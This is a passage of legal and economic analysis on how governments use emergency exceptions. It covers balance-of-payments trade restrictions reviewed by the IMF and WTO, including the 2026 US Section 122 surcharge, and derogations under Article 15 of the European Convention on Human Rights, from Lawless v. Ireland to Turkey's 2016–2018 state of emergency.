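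The IMF found that US reserves had fallen to a low level while the country's liabilities to foreign holders of dollars had become very high. It considered the surcharge "within the bounds of what is necessary" to stop a serious deterioration. But it preferred a change in exchange rates, and said the surcharge would be justified only until that became possible.

The US delegation reminded the others that Article XV of the GATT obliged them to accept the IMF's findings. The other delegations agreed that the US balance-of-payments situation was serious, but many did not agree that an import surcharge was the remedy. They thought the immediate cause was a massive outflow of short-term capital, which a surcharge would do little to stop. Developing countries pointed out that they bought more from the United States than they sold to it, and asked for an exemption. The United States refused because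 exemptions would have weakened the surcharge.

The IMF's finding thus settled whether the United States had a payments problem, but not how it should respond. It also set a condition for ending the surcharge. The United States removed the surcharge in December 1971, after the main industrial countries had agreed on new exchange rates. The IMF deserves little credit for the removal, since President Nixon had already tied it to exchange rates when he announced the surcharge.

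### India's restrictions, 1997 to 2001

India had restricted imports on balance-of-payments grounds for decades under Article XVIII:B, the version of the exception for developing countries. This version is easier to satisfy because reserves need only be "inadequate", not "very low", and the threat to them need not be imminent.

In 1991 India had a balance-of-payments crisis, with reserves of about $1 billion, enough for a few weeks of imports. By 1997 the reserves had recovered, but restrictions still covered 2,714 product lines. The IMF advised the committee that India no longer needed them. India offered to remove them over nine years, and then over seven. The United States and several other members considered this too slow, and the committee, which works by consensus, ended its talks that summer without agreement.

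Most of the dissatisfied members then settled with India, which agreed to phase out its restrictions over about six years. The United States instead brought a formal dispute, and the panel asked the IMF what India's position had been when the case began. The IMF replied that India had held $25.1 billion in reserves on 21 November 1997, 57 percent more than the $16 billion the IMF considered adequate, and that India faced neither a serious decline in reserves nor the threat of one.

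India's main defence was that a panel had no authority to judge balance-of-payments restrictions. It argued that this was a task for the committee and the General Council, where members could take account of a developing country's circumstances. If India had been right, any member could have kept its restrictions indefinitely by withholding its consent in the committee. The Appellate Body rejected the argument in August 1999. Under a footnote to the 1994 Understanding, members may use the dispute procedure for any matter arising from such restrictions.

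India also objected to the IMF's advice that it could manage its finances with ordinary macroeconomic policy. Under Article XVIII, a developing country cannot be required to lift restrictions on the ground that a different development policy would make them unnecessary. The Appellate Body answered that macroeconomic tools such as interest rates are not a development policy.

The panel never decided whether Article XV bound it to accept the IMF's conclusions. It weighed them alongside other data and reached the same result, and the Appellate Body approved this approach. This matters for the design of such reviews because a panel that merely repeated the IMF's conclusions would have let the IMF decide the case, and India had no right of appeal there.

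India agreed with the United States to lift the remaining restrictions in two stages, on 714 product lines by April 2000 and on 715 by April 2001. It did so, although it raised tariffs on some farm products, for which its tariff ceilings were well above the rates it had been charging. The last restrictions ended more than three years after the date for which the IMF had found India's reserves more than adequate, and India owed its trading partners no compensation for the delay.

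### The surcharge of 2026

Section 122 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the president impose a surcharge of up to 15 percent to deal with "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits. The U.S. Code's *Balance-of-payments authority* (2023) limits the surcharge to 150 days unless Congress extends it. President Trump was the first to use the section when he announced a 10 percent surcharge on 20 February 2026, the day of the Supreme Court's decision.

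The table counts days from the surcharge's first day in force.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | The surcharge takes effect |
| 20 March | 24 | The United States notifies the WTO |
| 5 May | 70 | The committee first discusses the surcharge |
| 7 May | 72 | The US trade court rules against it |
| 2 June | 98 | The WTO circulates the US Basic Document |
| 22 June | 118 | The committee discusses it again |
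| 24 July | 150 | The surcharge expires |
| 2 October | 220 | The committee ends its consultations |
| 12 October | 230 | The committee adopts its report, subject to confirmation |

The United States notified the surcharge 28 days after announcing it, within the 30-day limit. The four months allowed for consultations would alone have covered about four-fifths of the surcharge's duration. A measure this short can therefore end before anyone has judged it, even if the government follows the WTO's timetable.

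### Why the United States rejected the reserves test

The Basic Document measured the problem by the current account, which records trade in goods and services along with income from abroad, such as interest and dividends. It did not claim that American reserves were falling. According to Kanth (2026), in *WTO: US rules out easing 10% surcharge*, the document put the 2024 deficit at $1.2 trillion, or 4 percent of GDP, twice the average for 2013–19. It also reported that net income from abroad had turned negative for the first time since 1960, and that foreigners' holdings in the United States exceeded American holdings abroad by 90 percent of GDP.

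On 22 June American officials told the committee why they had disregarded reserves. The National Taxpayers Union's *USTR's Confused Defense of Section 122 Tariffs* quotes them as arguing that because the dollar is the world's reserve currency, the US Treasury could largely offset any threatened decline in reserves by printing more money. They proposed the net international investment position, the gap between foreign and American holdings, as a "proxy" for the reserves named in Article XII.

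The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and opposed the surcharge, puts US reserve assets at nearly $1.5 trillion, the highest ever. That is hard to reconcile with the official case. Much of the increase is probably due to the price of gold, but it still means the US is not running out of reserves. The proxy also worsens when foreigners invest in American factories, which the administration was encouraging them to do.

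Article XII exists for countries that may become unable to pay for their imports. The United States reasonably argued that reserves reveal little about the health of a country that borrows in its own floating currency. But if the dollar's position protects the United States from being unable to pay, that suggests it rarely needs the exception and does not justify giving it an easier test.

### The other members' questions

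Kanth reported from restricted documents that four members sent written questions before the June meeting. China asked whether any member with a deficit in goods and services could now restrict imports, and if not, why different members should face different tests. This question was the most damaging to the American position because many countries run such deficits every year, and a clause that all of them could use would no longer distinguish an emergency from ordinary trade.

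Brazil asked which Article XII conditions the United States was relying on and whether it had considered the advantages of issuing the world's reserve currency. It also asked how a 150-day surcharge could correct a long-term imbalance. The Basic Document made the last question hard to answer because it attributed the current account deficit to a shortfall of national saving and described it as having persisted since the 1990s.

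New Zealand cited the same admission about saving and asked how the surcharge could be no more than necessary to address a decline in reserves. Türkiye asked why the surcharge left out imports from Canada and Mexico if the United States needed to reduce its deficit with the whole world. It also asked why the United States chose 10 percent over a lower rate.

The 1994 Understanding calls for a plan to relax restrictions gradually. The United States replied that it had no plans to relax the surcharge, because American law already limited it to 150 days.

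### The IMF's view in 2026

The IMF gives the committee a statement on the finances of each country under review. The WTO's summary of how the review ended (WTO, 2026) reports no IMF finding that US reserves were low or in serious decline. The IMF's publicly reported views come mainly from its annual review of US economic policy, which both sides could quote.

The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called the US current account deficit "too big", as Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters, and the Basic Document cited the IMF's concern. But Nigel Chalk, head of its Western Hemisphere department, said the best way to reduce the deficit would be to cut government borrowing. The IMF also considered the risk of sovereign stress low and urged Washington to work with its partners to ease trade restrictions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IMF Urges US to Work with Partners to Ease Trade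 Restrictions* (2026).

In 1971 the IMF found that US reserves were low and accepted a surcharge for the time being. In 2026 it agreed that there was a deficit, but the test in Article XII concerns reserves. By relying on a deficit instead, the United States moved the dispute from a factual question, on which members must accept the IMF's findings, to a legal one about what Article XII means, on which Article XV does not give the IMF the final say.

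### The American courts

Two small importers and 24 states challenged the surcharge in the US Court of International Trade. On 7 May the court ruled 2–1 that the proclamation had not identified the kind of balance-of-payments deficit that Section 122 requires, according to Law Firm Alliance's *Court of International Trade Rejects 10% Section 122 Tariff* (2026). According to China's summary of the judgment, the court looked to three measures that Congress had in mind in 1974. One was the basic balance, which combines trade, services and long-term capital. The US delegation had itself called the basic balance the key to its difficulties in 1971.

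Judge Stanceu dissented. According to Honigman's *Court of International Trade Holds That Section 122 Tariffs Are Impermissible*, he argued that the statute is broad enough to cover a trade deficit.

The ruling had little immediate effect. The court granted relief only to the two companies and the state of Washington, which had imported goods itself. On 11 June an appeals court let the government keep collecting the surcharge, calling the government's case "likely to succeed on the merits" (ABC News, *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now*, 2026). Both sides were still filing briefs in that appeal in the autumn, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Federal Litigation Tracker*.

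The courts could nevertheless impose a cost that the WTO could not, because the government might have to refund at least some of the surcharge if it loses. The National Taxpayers Union estimated that the government would collect $35 billion before the surcharge expired. Any refund would go to American importers, but the foreign exporters who lost sales would get nothing.

### The duties that followed

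Congress did not extend the surcharge. At 12:01 a.m. on 24 July, new duties of 10 or 12.5 percent took effect on substantially all goods from 60 trading partners that supply 99.4 percent of US imports, according to EY's *USTR takes final action imposing tariffs on 60 trading partners* (2026). The United States imposed them under Section 301 of the same 1974 act, which targets unfair foreign practices. The stated reason was that these economies did not ban imports made with forced labour, or did not enforce a ban effectively.

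The timing and breadth of the forced-labour duties suggest that the aim was to keep a general tariff in place, although the US trade representative held hearings and reviewed more than 1,600 written comments before acting (USTR 2026). A week earlier, Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, reported that the administration was promising to replace the revenue it lost at the Supreme Court, and that trade lawyers expected it to substitute Section 301 duties before the deadline. Between February and July, the government justified broad tariffs first by a national emergency over trade deficits, then by the balance of payments, and finally by forced labour.

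The new duties do not expire after 150 days, and more may follow. *Forced Labor Tariffs Imposed on 86 Countries* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026) links to a November report of proposed Section 301 tariffs of 15 to 40 percent on 14 partners. Its country count is higher apparently because it lists the EU's member states separately. A group of states has sued over the forced labour duties too, but in August the trade court put their case on hold while it decides a sample case.

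### When the finding comes too late

India could not dispute that it held $25.1 billion in reserves, and it could hardly argue that this was too little once the IMF had said $16 billion was enough. Without the IMF's figure, the panel would have had to choose between Indian and American estimates. Similar uncertainty in the hat case of 1951 had favoured the government using the escape clause. Even so, India had ignored the IMF's advice in a committee that needed its consent, and it gave way only after a binding ruling that could have led to retaliation. A government that lost such a case now could block the ruling by appealing.

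The WTO did not reach a ruling in 2026. When the committee met again on 2 October, members noted that the surcharge had ended and that this concluded the consultations. The United States therefore bore no WTO penalty, whether or not its claim was valid. In terms of the earlier calculation, the chance that a reviewer would reject a false claim in time was close to zero, so even a very large penalty would not have deterred such a claim.

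The IMF's work may not have caused the delay. In 1971 it delivered its judgement within four weeks, in time to influence a surcharge that lasted only about four months. Reserve figures are published regularly, so the IMF could probably have told members by the end of March 2026 whether American reserves were in serious decline. Members could have used that answer to press for removal while the surcharge still had months to run, although the United States would presumably have repeated that reserves were the wrong measure.

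A ruling after the surcharge expired would also have been useful, because it could have settled whether a current account deficit is enough to invoke Article XII. Without a clear answer, any other government with a deficit can make the same argument for a 150-day surcharge of its own, and the United States can make it again without a waiting period.

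## Emergency derogations under the European Convention on Human Rights

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among the 46 members of the Council of Europe, lets a government suspend some rights during a war or another grave emergency, a step lawyers call a derogation. The government must give its reasons but owes the other members no compensation, as is also the case between trading partners when a government restricts imports to protect its reserves. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg may later decide whether the reasons were good enough.

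Compensation between governments would not suit the harm that derogations cause. A tariff hurts foreign exporters, whose governments can ask for something in return, but detention without trial mostly hurts people in the country that orders it, and other governments could not remedy that by suspending rights of their own. In Ireland v. United Kingdom, the European Court of Human Rights (1978) described the Convention as more than a set of reciprocal promises. Any member state can complain about a breach, even one that harmed none of its own citizens. The Court can order a losing state to pay the victims, but a state with a valid derogation owes nothing.

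### What Article 15 requires

The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) reproduces the clause and summarises the case law. A government that derogates must satisfy five conditions:

- There is a war or other "public emergency threatening the life of the nation".
- Its measures go no further than the situation strictly requires.
- The measures are consistent with its other obligations under international law.
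- It does not suspend the right to life (except for deaths from lawful acts of war), the bans on torture, inhuman treatment and slavery, or the rule against punishing acts that were not crimes at the time. Later protocols add the bans on the death penalty and on trying someone twice for the same offence.
- It keeps the Secretary General of the Council of Europe fully informed of the measures and the reasons for them, and reports when they end.

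The emergency must be actual or imminent, but it can be confined to one region. It must also be serious enough that ordinary restrictions are plainly inadequate. The Convention already lets governments limit some rights, such as freedom of expression, for public safety, so they need Article 15 only for measures that go beyond those limits.

To decide whether a measure was strictly required, the Court asks, among other things, whether ordinary laws would have been enough, whether the government used its powers for their stated purpose, and whether detainees had safeguards against abuse. It normally judges a government by what was known at the time.

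The condition about other international obligations has rarely mattered. In 1993 two detainees argued that a United Nations covenant required an official proclamation of the emergency, which Britain had never made. The Court considered the Home Secretary's formal statement to the House of Commons sufficient.

### What happens after notice

A government derogates by sending a letter to the Secretary General, usually with copies of its emergency laws. The Secretary General passes the information on to the other members. The government does not need anyone's approval. Unlike a WTO safeguard, a derogation has no expiry date, but the Court has read into Article 15 a duty to keep the need for emergency measures under review.

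A state can send its notice of derogation after the emergency measures take effect. Ireland sent one twelve days after its detention powers took effect in 1957, and the Court accepted this. Britain took three months to report its emergency measures in Cyprus in 1955. The European Commission of Human Rights, which until the late 1990s examined complaints before the Court did, considered that too long.

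Giving notice has few drawbacks for a government, because it does not have to admit to violating anyone's rights. Governments usually write that their measures "may" involve a derogation. If a case arises, the Court first asks whether the measure breaks the ordinary rules, and considers the derogation only if it does.

A notice of derogation limits a government to what it has declared. Turkey gave notice of an emergency in its south-east, then relied on it to defend the detention of six members of parliament in the capital, Ankara. In 1997 the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend the derogation to territory that the notice had not named, according to the Court's factsheet *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022).

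The Court cannot open a case itself. An individual who brings one must be a victim of the measure and must normally have tried the national courts first. Another state can bring a case without identifying a victim, and it can challenge an emergency law directly if the text is clear enough to show the breach. But states seldom have much reason to sue each other over how they treat their own residents, so most cases come from detainees or other people whom the measure has already harmed.

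### Detention in Ireland and Northern Ireland

The first case concerned the Irish Republican Army (IRA), an armed group fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. In July 1957, days after an ambush killed a policeman near the border, the Irish government activated its powers to detain people without trial. It held Gerard Lawless, who said he had left the IRA the year before, in a military camp for five months.

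In *Case of Lawless v. Ireland (No. 3)* (1961), Lawless argued that he should have come before a judge and that Ireland had faced no emergency. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that his detention broke the ordinary rules, so the outcome depended on the derogation. The Court defined an emergency as a crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. It found that the government had "reasonably deduced" that an emergency existed, based on the presence of a secret army on Irish territory, the army's attacks across the border, and the rise in violence since the autumn of 1956. But the Court also observed that Irish public institutions were working more or less normally, which is hard to reconcile with its definition.

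The Court examined the alternatives to detention more closely. Ordinary, special and military courts would have struggled to convict IRA members, because people were afraid to give evidence and most of the attacks took place in Northern Ireland. Closing the border would have harmed the whole population. The Court also gave weight to the safeguards. Parliament could cancel the powers by a simple vote, a commission of two judges and an army officer could order a detainee's release, and the government had promised to free anyone who undertook to obey the law. Lawless gave that undertaking in December 1957 and was released.

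The judgment may have rested on weak evidence. The book *Lawless v Ireland (1957–1961)* (2001) questions how well the Convention's institutions established the facts, and asks in its subtitle whether the case was an "international miscarriage of justice". Much of the material was closed to the public for decades.

In August 1971 the authorities in Northern Ireland began interning suspects without trial, and Ireland brought a case against Britain under the Convention. Ireland accepted that there was an emergency but argued that Britain's powers went beyond what the situation required. The European Court of Human Rights ruled 16–1 for Britain on this point. It had doubts about the emergency laws. Some set no time limit on detention and gave detainees no remedy except a restricted right to apply for bail, which the authorities later abolished. But the Court considered that the scale of the violence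 had made normal guarantees impossible, and noted that Britain had softened the laws in 1972 and 1973.

Britain did lose under the Convention's ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, which states cannot suspend even in an emergency. The Court found, by another 16–1 vote, that interrogators had subjected detainees to inhuman and degrading treatment by combining five techniques, including hooding, sleep deprivation and continuous noise. It did not have to consider whether the emergency made the techniques necessary. The judges were more divided on whether the techniques amounted to torture, and decided by 13–4 that they did not.

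Britain withdrew its derogation for Northern Ireland in August 1984. In the next two months, police arrested four terrorism suspects and held them without bringing them before a judge, the shortest for four days and six hours and the longest for nearly seven days. The Court ruled in Brogan v. United Kingdom in November 1988 that even the shortest of these periods was too long.

Britain kept the detention power, which dated from 1974, and gave notice of a new derogation 24 days after the Brogan judgment. Police then held two more suspects, Brannigan and McBride, one of them for four days, six hours and 25 minutes. That was almost the same length as the shortest detention in Brogan, but the Court found no violation in their case in 1993.

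The Court saw no reason to doubt that the new derogation was a genuine response to the continuing emergency. It accepted that Northern Ireland's judiciary was small and vulnerable to attack, and that involving judges in decisions to extend detention might damage public confidence in their independence. It also relied on the safeguards for detainees and on regular independent reviews of the law.

That reasoning may justify the power, but it does not explain why Britain had managed without a derogation for four years. The ruling in Brogan prompted the notice, not a new shock. When the EU later lost to Türkiye over steel, it similarly improved its legal justification and kept the measure.

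### Measures that went too far

The Court has been stricter when a government could not explain why it needed a particular measure. In November 1992 Turkish police arrested Zeki Aksoy on suspicion of aiding the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group fighting the state in south-eastern Turkey, and held him for at least fourteen days without access to a judge. Aksoy did not dispute that there was an emergency in the region, and the Court agreed in 1996, but it found that he had been detained for too long.

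Turkey had cited the difficulty of investigating terrorism over a vast area, but gave no detailed reasons why a judge could not have reviewed the detention. Aksoy's long isolation had also left him exposed to torture, which the Court found he had suffered. In Brannigan, Britain had a seven-day limit, stronger safeguards and a specific argument for not involving judges. The two rulings are therefore consistent, although Britain's argument was also open to question.

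After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain suspected some foreigners of links to al-Qaeda but could not deport them because they risked ill-treatment in their home countries. In November 2001 it gave notice of a derogation and took the power to detain them indefinitely without charge. In A. and Others v. United Kingdom, eleven detainees argued that any emergency was neither imminent nor temporary, and pointed out that no other member state had derogated.

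The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in December 2004 that there was an emergency but that the scheme was disproportionate. The government could detain only foreigners, although British citizens were also involved in terrorist networks. Britain was dealing with similar British suspects without the power, which suggested that it was not strictly necessary. Parliament repealed the scheme in March 2005.

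In 2009 the European Court reached the same conclusions. It accepted that there was an emergency, holding that a state need not wait for disaster to strike and noting the London bombings of July 2005. It followed the House of Lords on the scheme itself. If a country's highest court finds that a measure was not strictly required, the European Court will disagree only if that court misapplied the law or reached a manifestly unreasonable conclusion.

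A more recent French case concerned the purpose of the emergency powers. After the terrorist attacks of 2015, France gave notice of an emergency, citing the need to prevent further attacks. It then used its emergency powers to confine two people to their homes during that year's climate summit in Paris, because it feared that they might join violent protests. The European Court of Human Rights' *Ghid privind art. 15 din Convenția europeană a drepturilor omului* (2026), the Romanian edition of its guide, explains that in 2024 the Court accepted the emergency but found one of the two orders unjustified, because France had not shown that it helped to fight terrorism. The reasons in a notice can therefore limit how a government uses its emergency powers, even if nobody questions those reasons when the government gives notice.

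### The emergencies in Greece and Armenia

The Greek case of 1969 was the first in which a Convention body entirely rejected a government's claim of an emergency. Army officers had seized power in April 1967, and the following month their government informed the Council of Europe that it had suspended rights under the Greek constitution. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained. Greece replied that the European Commission of Human Rights could not review how a revolutionary government kept itself in power.

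The Commission examined the evidence anyway and concluded in November 1969 that the alleged emergency did not exist. It also criticised the notice, because Greece had not supplied all the relevant laws and had reported some measures four months late.

On 12 December 1969, the Greek foreign minister announced that Greece was leaving the Council of Europe, as the Council's Committee of Ministers prepared to vote on suspending it. Greece also withdrew from the Convention. It returned to the Council in 1974, after the military government fell.

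In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, staying had come to demand more of the government than membership was worth to it, because the officers would have had to restore the freedoms that threatened their rule. The review correctly identified a false claim, but the Council could not make the government comply, and its strongest sanction was to expel a member that was willing to leave.

The Armenian emergency of 2008 lasted twenty days. After a disputed presidential election, opposition supporters protested in the capital, Yerevan, for more than a week. On the morning of 1 March police cleared their main gathering place, and by night ten people had died in clashes elsewhere in the city. The president declared an emergency and barred the media from reporting on state and internal affairs unless they used official information. Security officers twice stopped the printing of Haykakan Zhamanak, an opposition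 newspaper, even though the disorder had ended early on 2 March.

The newspaper's publisher could not get an Armenian court to examine the ban. The Administrative Court held that only the Constitutional Court could review the president's decree, and the Constitutional Court held that a company had no right to request such a review.

In *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the situation had been serious but found that Armenia had failed to prove a threat to the life of the nation. The main crowd of several thousand had stayed peaceful. Small groups had committed violence in nearby streets, but there was no evidence that they had carried firearms or caused any of the deaths. The Court also thought that the earlier police operation might have contributed to the escalation. Article 15 does not expressly exclude emergencies that a government helps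 to create, but here the government's conduct weakened its claim.

The Court's guide suggests that the Commission looked so closely at Greece's claim partly because the complaining governments disputed the emergency in detail, whereas nobody disputed the emergencies in Northern Ireland and south-eastern Turkey. But this does not explain the whole pattern. Lawless and the detainees in A. and Others disputed the emergency and lost on that point, while the Armenian publisher took no explicit position on Article 15 and won.

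A better explanation may be whom the emergency powers targeted. Greece and Armenia used them against political opponents, while Ireland, Britain and, in Aksoy's case, Turkey faced armed groups. The evidence also mattered. Armenia could not show that protesters had carried the weapons described in its notice, or point to an independent national court that had found an emergency, as Britain could in 2009. Turkey's claim after the 2016 coup attempt was easier to accept because its Constitutional Court had already found a severe threat to the nation.

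### Years between the measure and the ruling

The table counts from the start of the measure or, for Brannigan and McBride and A. and Others, from the notice of derogation.

| Case | Measure | Emergency accepted? | Measure accepted? | Time to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawless | Detention without trial, 1957 | Yes | Yes | 4 years |
| Greek case | Suspension of constitutional rights, 1967 | No | No | 2½ years |
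| Ireland v. United Kingdom | Internment, 1971 | Yes | Yes | 6 years 5 months |
| Brannigan and McBride | Up to seven days without a judge, 1988 | Yes | Yes | 4 years 5 months |
| Aksoy | Fourteen days without a judge, 1992 | Yes | No | 4 years 1 month |
| A. and Others | Indefinite detention of foreign suspects, 2001 | Yes | No | 7 years 3 months |
| Dareskizb | Ban on a newspaper, 2008 | No | No; the ban violated freedom of expression | 13½ years |

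In four of these cases, the measure had ended before the ruling. Only the Greek, Brannigan and Aksoy cases concerned emergency regimes still in force. A court this slow can correct emergency measures only if they last a long time, so a government that expects to need its powers for a few weeks can be fairly sure of keeping them for that long.

The Armenian publisher applied to the Court in December 2008, so nearly all of the delay occurred in Strasbourg. By the time it won, its former editor-in-chief, Nikol Pashinyan, was prime minister, as Public Radio of Armenia noted, so the judgment did not embarrass those in office who had to respond to it. The Court still had around 53,450 pending cases in early 2026, down 11 percent from a year earlier, according to ECHR Blog's *The Court's Annual Report and Opening of the Judicial Year* (2026).

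False claims are also harder to deter when reviewers rarely reject them. If the reviewer in the earlier example rejected only one false claim in ten instead of half, the penalty needed to deter such claims would rise from 8 to 40. The Court can award victims money and damage a government's reputation, which may matter a great deal to a democracy. But the officers who ruled Greece probably would not have given up power to avoid either.

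National courts can review a derogation sooner than the European Court. The House of Lords ruled on Britain's detention scheme more than four years before the European Court did, but this was still about three years after the derogation, and some of the detainees had spent those three years in prison.

### The dispute over deference

The Court calls the latitude it leaves to governments the margin of appreciation. In Ireland v. United Kingdom it held that national authorities are in principle better placed than an international judge to decide both whether an emergency exists and what they must do about it, because they are in "direct and continuous contact with the pressing needs of the moment". The margin is wide but not unlimited. Judging by the cases, the Court appears to defer more to governments on whether an emergency exists than on how they respond to it.

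Critics argue that this deference lets emergencies become permanent. The Court's factsheet describes derogations as temporary, but according to its guide, including the August 2026 edition, the Court has never expressly required an emergency to be temporary. In rulings from 1978 to 2001, the Court accepted that Northern Ireland faced an emergency. Kushtrim Istrefi and Stefan Salomon, who edited the collection described in ECHR Blog's *Special issue on ECHR and derogations* (2019), use the term "entrenched derogations" in the title of their own article.

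A genuine emergency can last for decades, as the violence in Northern Ireland did, and a fixed time limit would have ended the derogation there whether or not the danger had passed. A stronger criticism is that governments keep using emergency measures without adding adequate safeguards. A government has little time to design safeguards in the first weeks of a crisis, but it can hardly blame urgency for their absence after fourteen years, as with Britain's detention power in 1988. The Court has accepted the principle behind this criticism, since it allows safeguards to develop gradually and requires stronger justification as an emergency becomes less intense.

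Defenders of deference start from the government's responsibility for public safety. Judge Maridakis, who sat in the Lawless case, wrote in his *Individual Opinion of Mr. G. Maridakis* (1961) that when a state's survival is at stake, "no one can demand that it refrain from taking special emergency measures". A government also has intelligence that it cannot safely publish, and people may die if a judge wrongly rejects its claim.

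This argument is strongest on whether a threat exists. It is much weaker on whether a detainee could see a judge after four days, because that depends less on secrets and judges understand it well. A government may also know more than the judges and still be dishonest about what it knows.

National courts offer a partial solution, if they are independent. In A. and Others, the British government showed secret evidence to a special tribunal, and all but one of the British judges who heard the case accepted that the danger was credible. When the European Court defers to such a finding, it relies on judges who have checked the government's claim. It has less reason to defer if no national court has examined the claim, as in Armenia, because it then has only the government's word.

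Defenders also worry that governments would defy a stricter Court or leave the Convention. *Of outrage and misunderstanding* (2018), a study of both governments' archives, finds that Ireland's case against Britain let it visibly support the nationalist minority in Northern Ireland while giving up little, and that British officials' anger at being sued influenced Britain's strategy. Yet Britain stayed in the Convention after it lost on the five techniques, and again after Brogan.

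Greece did leave, but it was a dictatorship facing suspension. None of these cases shows how an established democracy would react if the Court ruled, during a violent conflict, that no emergency existed. The fear of defiance may be justified, but it remains untested because the Court has deferred to governments.

Governments have other ways to press for more latitude. Protocol No. 15, a recent amendment, added a principle to the Convention's preamble that states share responsibility with the Court for protecting rights. In May 2026, all 46 members adopted a declaration on how courts should interpret the Convention, according to ObiterJ's *The European Convention on Human Rights* (2026). The declaration is not binding and mainly concerns immigration, but it lets governments seek more deference from the Court without defying a judgment or leaving the Convention.

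## Turkey's state of emergency, 2016 to 2018

Turkey derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights after a failed coup in July 2016. The emergency was real, as the European Court of Human Rights accepted. But the government also used it to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees, and the police and courts jailed journalists, judges and teachers on weak evidence. The Court ruled against many of these measures, usually years later, and Turkey has complied with some of the rulings and ignored others.

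### The coup attempt and the decrees

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to seize power. The plotters bombed the parliament building, and about 250 people, not counting plotters, died that night. The government blamed the religious movement inspired by Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States. The movement denies taking part. A state of emergency began on 20 July, and Turkey gave notice of its derogation the next day, without naming the rights it would suspend.

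The emergency allowed the government to issue decrees with the force of law. The first decree raised the limit on police custody to 30 days. According to the Council of Europe's *Country Factsheet* (2026), Turkey had cut the limit to seven days in 1997, from as many as 30 in emergency regions, after losing the Aksoy case, which concerned fourteen days of detention without review by a judge. A 2001 constitutional amendment lowered the limit to four days but made an exception for emergencies. The government used that exception within days of the coup attempt and did not reduce the 30-day limit until January 2017.

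Other decrees dismissed public employees by publishing lists of their names. One of them removed more than 50,000 civil servants and barred them from ever returning, according to the European Court of Human Rights in *Köksal v. Turkey (dec.)* (2017). The Globe Post (2017) reported over 150,000 dismissals by June 2017, while a government commission later counted about 125,700 by decree. The higher figure probably includes people who lost their jobs in other ways. The UN human rights office estimated that the authorities arrested nearly 160,000 people in the first 18 months of the emergency.

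Parliament extended the emergency seven times, by three months each time. While it was in force, Turkey held a referendum that expanded the president's powers and an election that President Erdoğan won. The emergency ended on 18 July 2018, less than four weeks after that election.

Parliament then wrote some of the emergency powers into ordinary law, much as the EU replaced its steel safeguard with a law that had no end date. For another three years, Turkish authorities could dismiss public employees over alleged terrorist links and hold some suspects for up to twelve days without charge. Provincial governors could bar people from an area for up to 15 days. The new law should have been harder to defend than the decrees because the derogation no longer covered it, but review still depended on someone bringing a case.

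### The inquiry commission and the Köksal decision

In December 2016 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, gave its opinion on the decrees. It accepted that Turkey had grounds to declare an emergency but concluded that the government had gone too far. The decrees dismissed people permanently, without giving individual reasons. The Commission recommended that an independent body examine each case, but its opinions are not binding.

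Dismissed officials had no obvious way to appeal. Turkey's Constitutional Court held that it could not review emergency decrees, according to the Human Rights Foundation (2019), so thousands of people applied directly to the European Court of Human Rights. Pending applications from Turkey rose from about 7,600 shortly after the coup attempt to 24,600 at the end of May 2017, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey and the ECHR’s coup attempt challenge*.

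In January 2017 the government issued a decree creating a seven-member commission to hear these complaints. Ministers chose five of the members. Five months later the European Court ruled on the case of Gökhan Köksal, a primary school teacher dismissed by decree the previous September. It declared his application inadmissible because he had not first applied to the new commission. The court held that doubts about his chances there did not excuse him from applying, but that Turkey would later have to prove that the commission was effective.

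The commission did not start taking applications until 17 July 2017, almost six weeks after the decision, as Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog about the Court, pointed out. The Court rejected about 25,000 cases over arrests and dismissals without examining their merits, largely ignoring the Venice Commission's criticisms, according to Soldatov and Tokmak. By the end of October 2017, pending applications from Turkey had fallen to 8,300.

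The commission finished its work in January 2023. By its own count, it had accepted about 18,000 of 127,000 applications. Even though the government had appointed most of its members, it found that about one in seven applicants should not have lost their jobs or suffered other penalties. Rejected applicants had to appeal to the administrative courts and then the Constitutional Court before they could return to the Strasbourg court.

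### Journalists, judges and Osman Kavala

The European Court ruled faster on detention. Police arrested the journalists Şahin Alpay and Mehmet Hasan Altan in the summer of 2016. Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled in January 2018 that their detention was unlawful, but lower courts refused to release them. On 20 March 2018 the European Court reached the same conclusion.

The European Court of Human Rights agreed with Turkey's Constitutional Court that the coup attempt had threatened the life of the nation. It also agreed that the right to liberty would mean nothing if the authorities could jail people without strong evidence of a crime, and that no emergency could "strictly require" such detention. The court awarded Şahin Alpay and Mehmet Altan €21,500 each in damages. Alpay had moved to house arrest a few days before the judgment, and Altan left prison in June 2018.

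Later rulings gave Turkey's derogation from the Convention even less effect. The government never changed the rule in Turkish law that pre-trial detention requires concrete evidence, so detaining people without it was illegal even during the emergency. As the European Court of Human Rights explains in its guide, there was therefore no emergency measure for the derogation to cover.

The authorities had also detained many judges, including Alparslan Altan of the Constitutional Court. Turkish law protected judges from ordinary arrest unless the police caught them in the act, and the courts stretched that exception to cover suspected membership of an illegal organisation. The European Court rejected this reading in 2019. In 2021 it awarded €5,000 each to 427 judges and prosecutors, about €2.1 million in total. That is a small sum for a state, especially if the detentions helped the government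 control the courts.

Turkey has openly refused to obey the rulings on Osman Kavala, a businessman and human rights campaigner in custody since October 2017. In December 2019 the European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had no reasonable grounds to suspect him of a crime and had detained him to silence him. A Turkish court sentenced him to life imprisonment in April 2022, and that July the European Court held that Turkey had failed to comply with its 2019 ruling.

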